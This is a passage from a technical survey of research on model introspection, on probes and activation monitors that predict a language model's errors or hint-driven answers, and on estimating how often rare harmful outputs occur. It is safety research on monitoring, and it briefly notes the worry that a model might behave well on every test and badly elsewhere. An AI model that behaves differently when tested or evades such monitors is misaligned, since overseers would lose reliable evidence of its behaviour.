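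Similarity between models may explain some of the positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Song and colleagues that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and that every model is most similar to itself. Li and colleagues' results support this. When they trained models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and more capable model, scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first matched its activations to the smaller model's.

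Similarity could also account for the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. Someone who believes that new employees are the most likely to leave will use this belief both to make predictions and to explain them, without examining how they made any particular prediction. A model's explanation may help predict its next answer for the same reason. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, but they compared each model with models from other families, which probably have somewhat different beliefs. Comparing each model with closely related ones would be a stricter test.

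A model might also report its preferences accurately because training has stored a fact about them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility for models fine-tuned to have random preferences. The models could describe these preferences, which other models couldn't guess, but fine-tuning may have taught them the description along with the preference. A stored fact is as useful for predicting behaviour as direct self-observation, until the behaviour changes and the fact becomes out of date.

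Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model's explanations keep up when its behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how it would have behaved before the training. The training also shifted its behaviour, so some of the explanations it learned from were no longer true of it. A penalty for departing from the original behaviour kept this shift small. On new cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

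Guo and colleagues then used activation patching to compare how internal changes affected Qwen's answers and its explanations. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across layers and tokens, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because both outputs depend on the same question, but the difference suggests that the explanations had come to rely on the same internal processes as the answers. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a lead over another model, since similarity can't explain why the explanations followed the new behaviour rather than the old. However, the tasks were narrow, and when Karvonen and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to Qwen3-8B's training, its predictions about CHIVE claims didn't improve.

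## Training probes to forecast errors and unfamiliar cases

Karvonen and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples to train a model to predict its own behaviour. A probe, or small classifier of activations, is a much cheaper way to use labelled examples. The most common kind is linear and gives the probability of some behaviour, such as a wrong answer:

probability = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights of the same length as x, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the true label).

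A probe is trained to predict one behaviour, whereas a logit lens or a sparse autoencoder works the same way for every behaviour. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are learned. If part of the activation is the same on every input, it adds a constant to w · x, and training can set b to cancel that constant.

A probe may predict errors from information that has little to do with the model's decision. Suppose a model gets most geography questions right and most chemistry questions wrong. A probe that only recognises chemistry would predict the model's errors well, but so would a program that recognises chemistry from the text of the questions. Neither could identify which chemistry questions the model will get right. A probe therefore has to beat a classifier trained on the text with the same labels. It should also beat the model's output confidence and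 a capable language model reading the transcript.

### Errors predicted from the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six models at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. Their probe is even simpler than the one above. Its weights are the average activation on questions the model got right minus the average on questions it got wrong. They trained it on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. One baseline was a classifier trained on a numerical summary of the question's text. The other was the model's own estimate, as a percentage, of its chance of being right. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

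| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| School maths word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The text classifier did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, so testing only on familiar questions would have suggested that the activations add nothing. The classifier had probably learned which kinds of trivia each model answers correctly, which doesn't help with other subjects. The probe transferred much better to new facts and worked well with only 160 training questions. No method did much better than guessing on the word problems.

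When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score for that question was usually very low, which suggests that the probe measures something like confidence. The model's output confidence is therefore the obvious baseline, but the table leaves it out. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares the two for Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions. A probe applied just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the model's calibrated output confidence.

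Training a probe on a different model's activations also tests whether the probe has learned only about the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On full test sets, only Gemma 2 9B's errors were easier to predict from its own activations than from another model's, by about 0.02. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so its advantage probably reflects better representations of the questions.

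The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions that only one model got right. On these, each model's own activations predicted its errors better than another model's did, by 0.015 to 0.034 on average across layers. In mathematics, a model's own activations gave no advantage. Selecting questions on which the models disagree puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will answer correctly is then a sign that the first will be wrong. The gap may therefore exaggerate how useful a model's own activations are, but it is still evidence that they contain something specific to that model.

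Errors also become harder to predict when a model reasons at length before answering. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether the most common of five answers to a maths problem would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe | Classifier on the problem's words | Problem length |
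|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The word classifier's performance declined along with the probe's, probably because more of the outcome depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written. The probe still outperformed the word classifier here, but for one small Qwen model, problem length predicted errors better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

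Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict how hard secondary-school students had found each problem. These predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' results, whereas predictions of the model's own success rate correlated at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the true rate. Much of the information a probe can easily extract is evidently about the problem. The researchers could still use the success predictions to send each problem to a suitable model, which matched the best single model on one maths benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

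### Using features that affect the answer

A probe may rely on a correlation that disappears when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues argue that the safest features are those the model uses to reach its answer. In their price task, for example, Llama 3 8B has to work out whether a price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. They look for a few directions in the activations that carry such an intermediate result. To check a set of directions, they move one prompt's result into another prompt:

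new activation = part of the second prompt's activation outside the directions + part of the first prompt's activation along them

If the answer changes as the transferred result implies, the directions probably carry it. Huang and colleagues then predict errors in two ways.

Counterfactual simulation inserts the new prompt's intermediate result into k prompts that the model answered correctly:

score = share of the k runs that give the answer the inserted result implies

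A low score suggests that the model hasn't computed the result properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong.

Value probing trains a linear classifier on the same directions to read the intermediate result, such as "above the lower bound" or "below the lower bound". The score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value, so an activation close to the boundary between two values gets a low score. Training doesn't require any examples of wrong answers.

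Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, altering the inputs to each task in two ways. The table gives the AUROC for one alteration per task and shows only the best of four versions of the confidence score. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
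| Choosing the right name in a sentence, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten alterations, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. On unaltered inputs, it averaged 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary probe, so most of its advantage appears on altered inputs.

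Counterfactual simulation has an advantage in this comparison because it runs the model k extra times. Someone with black-box access could use the same number of runs to test reworded prompts and count how often the answer stays the same, but the study doesn't include this baseline. Counterfactual simulation also requires knowing in advance roughly how the model solves the task.

A fairer test of causal features is to train the same kind of probe on them and on the prompt's last token, which needs no extra runs. Averaged over the ten alterations, the scores were 0.78 for the causal-feature probe, 0.71 for the last-token probe and 0.72 for the standard confidence score. The last-token probe had clearly beaten the confidence score on unaltered inputs, but it lost that advantage when the inputs changed.

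### Predicting which rule a model will follow

A feature can also predict behaviour without helping to produce it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, first released in July 2025, predicts how a whole model will treat unfamiliar inputs. Its researchers trained 270 small models with one to three layers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
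- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a model can get a perfect score with either. The unfamiliar strings, such as "())(", satisfy only the counting rule.

The researchers tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. Each layer has several attention heads, which can each attend to different tokens. The researchers call a head hierarchical if the amount of attention it gives each position reliably separates positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. In "())(", for example, the third bracket breaks the rule because it has no opening bracket to match. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that mostly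 followed the rule, 68% had a hierarchical head.

The natural baseline is how each model was trained, meaning its number of layers, its number of heads and its weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The researchers compared predictors on models they had held back, some trained with the same settings as the others and some with new settings:

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar settings | AUROC, new settings |
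|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Attention is therefore worth examining mainly when the training settings are new or unknown. The five statistics, such as the largest attention weight, don't measure nesting, but they predicted slightly better than the pattern chosen for its meaning.

The researchers tested whether the models rely on hierarchical heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Most models with hierarchical heads had a kind that attends either to rule-breaking positions or to the other positions, depending on how the string ends. These models followed the nesting rule more often after losing their attention patterns, so the heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. Models with a rarer kind of head, which always attends to rule-breaking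 positions, followed the rule less often under the same change, as expected. In a second test, 79 models turned English statements into questions. A head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76, but disabling it had almost no effect.

These results show that non-causal readouts can also predict behaviour. A causal effect doesn't guarantee good predictions, either. Huang and colleagues found that some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

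Causal features still seem the safer choice when conditions change. The link between hierarchical heads and the nesting rule was found in a group of similarly trained models, and it weakened in models trained with new settings. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to know what causes it. For example, disabling the most common hierarchical heads to suppress the nesting rule would have strengthened the rule.

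### Original activations and replayed text

Denamganaï's probe could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether this requires the activations from the run in which the model saw the hint. Four models read an anecdote and a user's hint, then judged in one token whether the anecdote's writer was in the wrong. A monitor predicted whether the answer would have differed without the hint. The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switches on after the answer, so it can read every layer and token of the exchange.

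Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on the original run and others on replays in which the same model read a modified version of the exchange. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
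| Monitor, same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system prompt added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run did best for every model, but beat the best replay by at most 0.014. The answer margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, did almost as well without training or access to activations. A model that only slightly prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint.

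The replays may work so well because the monitor is built from the target model and can recompute what that model would have answered. The original activations often helped more on a harder group of examples, where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint mattered. Every method did worse on these examples, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. The comparison doesn't include a stronger language model reading the exchange, a baseline that no activation tool beat in CHIVE. The task is also much narrower than CHIVE's.

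*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained probes on activations with and without a description of the monitoring task in the prompt. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), adding the description improved safety monitoring on unfamiliar data. A probe trained with the description may be detecting the model's own answer to the task, so the baselines should include the model's written answer. Otherwise, the test can't separate the probe's contribution from the effect of prompting the model to do the task.

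### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

A probe can also take a sparse autoencoder's features as input instead of the raw activation. Training picks out the useful features, so it doesn't matter if their labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added probes that use 16 or 128 autoencoder features to a set of ordinary probing methods. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, adding them slightly lowered performance. More options can lower performance because the method that looks best during selection may do worse on the test data.

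The paper describes this as unsurprising, since a preference for a few meaningful features adds little when there is plenty of good training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from DeepMind, reports that this preference mostly doesn't help on unfamiliar data either.

Autoencoder features make a probe easier to read. *GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors from short logical rules, such as "feature A and not feature B". On 24 tasks with Gemma 2 9B, rules averaging 3.8 features were 80.49% accurate, compared with 81.66% for a probe using all roughly 16,000 features. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than the rules but can't be read as a short rule.

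*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as often faster and cheaper than classifiers that read the text. A probe that only matches a text classifier's accuracy can therefore still be worth using in a monitoring service, where cost may matter more than a point of accuracy. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the activations contain anything the text lacks. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small rounding differences sometimes changed the text a model generated, which changed the probe's verdict. Average accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, so the paper recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

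## Estimating how often an output occurs without sampling

A probe forecasts what a model will do on one input. A forecast of how often an output occurs has to beat plain sampling, which counts the output in N random runs. If the output has a small probability p, then

expected count = N × p

relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

If an output has a probability of one in a million, a tester who samples 10,000 runs has about a 99% chance of never seeing it. Otherwise, the tester will nearly always see it once and estimate a probability that is a hundred times too high. To reduce the relative error to 10%, the tester needs about 100 occurrences, which takes about 100 million runs.

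Wu and Hilton asked whether a model's internals allow better estimates from the same number of runs. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each input is a string of 21 to 34 independent tokens, most of them random. The tokens come from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words weighted by frequency. The rare event is the model outputting a particular token, which happens when that token gets the highest logit.

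### Searching for the rare inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the output is common, and then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0) × (original probability of the input / new probability of the input)

Suppose a model outputs a certain token only when the last two words are both "blue", and each is "blue" one time in a thousand. The output has a probability of one in a million. If the new distribution makes each word "blue" half the time, the output occurs in a quarter of runs. Each occurrence counts as (0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004, so the expected average over all runs is a quarter of that, or one in a million. About 300 runs give a relative error of 10%.

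Finding a good distribution is hard, and Wu and Hilton use gradients of the target token's logit to choose one. Their simpler method raises the probability of each input token according to its average effect on that logit, treating each position separately. Their more flexible method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that affect the logit jointly.

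Both methods require finding real inputs that produce the output, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. We can estimate how often a chosen hash occurs by treating hashes as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

### Extrapolating from the activations

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to activations from ordinary runs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the output, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. The simplest version assumes that the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit follows a normal distribution, and estimates how often that gap reaches zero.

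Wu and Hilton's main version is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD):

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activation for each, just before the unembedding matrix.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose one direction and split each activation into a, the part along that direction, and b, everything else. The rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated.
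4. Treat a and b as independent, and add every a to every b. This turns n activations into n² synthetic ones.
5. Report the share of synthetic activations that give the target token the highest logit.

From 65,536 runs, QLD gets about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single interval, so the program sorts the a's and counts how many fall inside it instead of checking every activation.

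For example, suppose a and b are single numbers and the target token appears only when a + b is more than 5. Four runs give the pairs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). No sum exceeds 3, so counting gives an estimate of zero. QLD recombines the values into 16 pairs, and one of them, a = 3 with b = 3, passes the threshold, so its estimate is 1/16. That is reasonable if a and b are independent and the four runs missed this combination by chance. But in these runs, one number is always zero when the other isn't. If that always holds, the output never occurs and QLD's estimate is wrong. The correlation in this data is zero in both cases, so making a and b uncorrelated doesn't prevent the error.

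QLD also gains little unless a and b contribute about equally to the output. In Wu and Hilton's example, where both parts are normally distributed and the output has probability p, QLD needs about 1/p runs if only a matters, the same as counting, but about 1/√p if a and b matter equally. For a probability of one in a hundred million, that reduces the number of runs from 100 million to 10,000. The activations have 512 dimensions and a covers only one, so its direction must be unusually important for a to contribute as much as b. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest rescaled activation that produces the target token.

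### Ranking the methods

If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions, with up to 256 target tokens for each:

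| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for naive sampling, which would almost always return zero for tokens this rare. Importance sampling did best on all three models, and QLD clearly beat the constant. But QLD's lead over the constant shrank as the models got deeper, and on the four-layer model it varied a lot, from a large gain on English words (2.70 to 1.57) to almost none on hexadecimal characters (2.48 to 2.43). With many more runs, QLD improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so its false assumption of independence limits its accuracy.

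The comparison favours importance sampling more than it appears to, because the budget of 65,536 runs applies to each token separately. QLD reuses the same runs for all 256 tokens, while importance sampling needs new runs for each, or about 17 million in total. Naive sampling with 17 million runs would find a one-in-a-million token about 17 times, so for someone interested in many outputs at once, it is a stronger baseline than it appears in the table.

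Importance sampling also returns zero when it finds no input that produces the output, and the loss for an estimate of zero is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoid infinite losses by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. It scores the unadjusted estimates instead, using a loss that stays finite at zero.

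The paper also proposes a new way to extrapolate from activations. It treats a rare event as a series of more common ones, so a probability of one in a million becomes six successive steps of one in ten. The method fits a distribution to the activations and draws samples from it. It keeps the samples closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies at random, and repeats the process with a higher threshold for closeness. The estimate is the product of the fractions of samples kept at each step.

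When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates are much worse, as when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, because its estimates tend to be too high. Both methods can also count activations that no real text would produce.

### Rare outputs of larger models

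Single tokens from tiny models are very different from the failures that worry developers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies how often a full-size model responds harmfully when given the same request many times. It uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour and then correcting for the steering. On most requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

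*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method uses the model's internal representations to estimate which partly written responses are more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts sampling effort towards them. It gave more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

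On trained language models, these methods do better than counting sampled outputs because they use the models' internals. But they use the internals only to guide the sampling, so a search that never reaches a harmful response provides no evidence about how rare such responses are.

### An estimate from the weights alone

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026; a different Wu) estimate the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of feed-forward layers without attention. They are untrained, with random weights, and each input is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution.

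The algorithm passes a summary of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, in the form of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K:

1. At the input, every average is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
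2. At each weight matrix W, the new averages are W × (old averages), and the new covariances are W × (old covariances) × (W transposed). Higher orders follow the same pattern.
3. At each activation function, the algorithm approximates the function with polynomials and uses them to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, it reports the averages.

Suppose a neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 3,400 runs. The inputs to the next layer are no longer normally distributed, so using only their averages and covariances gives a slightly wrong answer.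 Including higher cumulants corrects part of the error.

This works best in wide networks, where each neuron adds up so many signals that the total is close to normal. If n is the width, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes computation proportional to

- n²/ε² for sampling
- n/ε² for their best algorithm

The saving therefore grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, independent and normally distributed weights, and a fixed number of layers as the width grows. The error is an average over such random networks, and the desired ε² must be at most about 1/n². The proof also requires polynomial activation functions. The experiments used ReLU, which isn't polynomial, but the error still shrank with width as predicted.

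In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by making the final step output 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, which sampling that many runs would almost always estimate as zero. It outperformed every other method they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

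No one has shown any of this for a trained language model, which has attention layers, weights shaped by training and text as input. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying as a network learns. Earlier researchers trained small classifiers, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, by tracking only averages and covariances. That shows the approach can be useful during training, but not that its estimates of rare events would stay accurate.

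### The conjecture that sampling can always be matched

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind both papers, thinks the result for random networks is one case of a general rule. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, calls this the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, it proposes, there is an estimator that works by reasoning about the network's structure and does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of them, which can be about as long as the weights themselves. In the time that 1/ε² runs would take, it must achieve

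average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

The averages on both sides cover many randomly chosen questions about the network. With a single question, the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, its estimate can't rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a simple analysis of the network suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would correct the estimate of 0 only for those 100 inputs, unless the explanation gave a reason to expect the same output on others. This matters if a model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

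The argument for the principle is that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" 49% of the time, where a rough calculation predicts 50%. Perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give "yes". An explanation can identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can then check the combinations. Knowing the structure can sometimes greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. ARC calculates that estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million samples, while estimating the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

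The proof for random MLPs supports the conjecture, as does ARC's work on other random problems, such as estimating the share of space where several random conditions all hold. But random weights have no learned structure, so the estimators in these cases don't need an explanation of it, and the part of the conjecture that matters most for trained models is almost untested. ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the high-order cumulants that the algorithm drops may be the largest.

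*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, says the group doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", meaning one where an estimator has to use learned structure. It says continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Real inputs are another obstacle because nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. The account proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically, but ARC has spent little time on this.

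ARC's methods become less reliable with depth even on random, untrained MLPs. When it launched a public contest in 2026 to improve its estimates for these networks, ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as the networks get deeper. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and that the best entries mostly used variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports one team's calculation that the standard formula method would have come only about fifth even if every approximation had been replaced by the exact value.

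These results are stronger evidence against the current algorithms than against the conjecture, which claims only that a good enough algorithm exists. The conjecture is hard to refute because failing to find such an algorithm doesn't prove that none exists.

It may be impossible to find a suitable explanation from the finished weights, even if one exists. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle hide a computation in the same way. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it forms, which an outside auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't do.
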